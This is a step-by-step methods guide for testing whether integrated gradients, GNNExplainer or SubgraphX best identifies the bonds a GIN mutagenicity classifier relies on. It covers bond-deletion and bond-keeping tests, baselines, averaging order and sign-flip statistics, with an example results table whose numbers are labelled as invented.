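Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether integrated gradients, GNNExplainer or SubgraphX best identifies the bonds that a mutagenicity classifier relies on. The classifier is a three-layer GIN with a sum readout, and the data are the 4,337 molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset.

1. **Fix the design.** Choose the main score, the explanation sizes and all explainer settings on validation molecules. Choosing them on the test molecules would favour methods with more settings to tune.
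2. **Train ten networks.** Use the same data split and ten random seeds. Keep every network with a validation accuracy of at least 75% that predicts both classes regularly, and report how many fail. A requirement of 95% would probably exclude all of them, since Zheng and colleagues' classifiers reached 81–82% on these data.
3. **Select 200 test molecules.** Take 100 from each true class. Nerini and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 examples for a first assessment and at least 200 for validation before deployment. For each network, fix the target as its predicted class for the intact molecule, because the aim is to explain the network's decision. Include wrong predictions, but also report them separately.
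4. **Check tolerance to missing bonds.** Delete a random 10% of the bonds and measure the fall in accuracy. If it is large, add a test designed for distribution shift, such as SimOAR.
5. **Run the explainers.** Run integrated gradients once, and GNNExplainer and SubgraphX five times each because they involve randomness. Score every run and average the scores. Keeping the best run would amount to tuning on the test, and averaging the explanations first would test a method that most users don't run.
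6. **Rank whole bonds.** Add the scores for the two directions of each bond, so that the test never removes only one direction. Break ties at random several times. The numbering of atoms in a data file may follow the molecule's structure, so breaking ties by number could introduce a hidden ranking.
7. **Delete the top bonds.** Remove 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the bonds and keep all atoms. Record the fall in the margin between the target class and the other class, which doesn't level off when the network is confident. For this GIN, deleting a bond and suppressing its messages give the same result, so one removal operation is enough.
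8. **Keep only the top bonds.** Repeat the test with only the selected bonds present. GNNExplainer optimises sufficiency, so this result is partly circular for it, and the deletion result provides a check. Compare SubgraphX separately, matching the number of bonds for each molecule.
9. **Run the baselines.** Put 100 random orders and one degree order through the same tests on the same molecules.
10. **Average in the right order.** Average over runs for each molecule, then over molecules for each network, separately by predicted class, and finally over networks. Compute the difference between two methods within each network before averaging, because both methods face the same network and molecules. To obtain a 95% interval, repeatedly draw ten networks with replacement and recompute the average difference.

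The number of networks limits how small a p-value the experiment can produce. Di Mauro and colleagues use a sign-flip test, which checks how often an average difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if the sign of each network's difference were random. Ten networks allow 1,024 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With five networks it is 2/32, or about 0.06, so the result would miss the usual threshold of 0.05 even if one explainer scored better on every network.

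The main table could look like this. The numbers are invented, and the fall in the margin is an average over the five sizes.

| Predicted class | Order | Fall in margin | Lead over degree order (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | Integrated gradients | 2.1 | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.2) |
| Mutagenic | GNNExplainer | 1.3 | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) |
| Mutagenic | Degree order | 1.2 | |
| Mutagenic | Random order | 0.8 | −0.4 (−0.5 to −0.3) |
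| Non-mutagenic | Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) |
| Non-mutagenic | GNNExplainer | 0.2 | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) |
| Non-mutagenic | Degree order | 0.2 | |
| Non-mutagenic | Random order | 0.1 | −0.1 (−0.2 to 0.0) |

In this example, integrated gradients clearly beats the degree order for mutagenic predictions. GNNExplainer beats the random order by 0.5, but its lead over the degree order could be zero, so there is little evidence that it found more than well-connected bonds. No method has a clear lead for non-mutagenic predictions. The networks may treat that class as the default, in which case there may be no decisive bond to delete.
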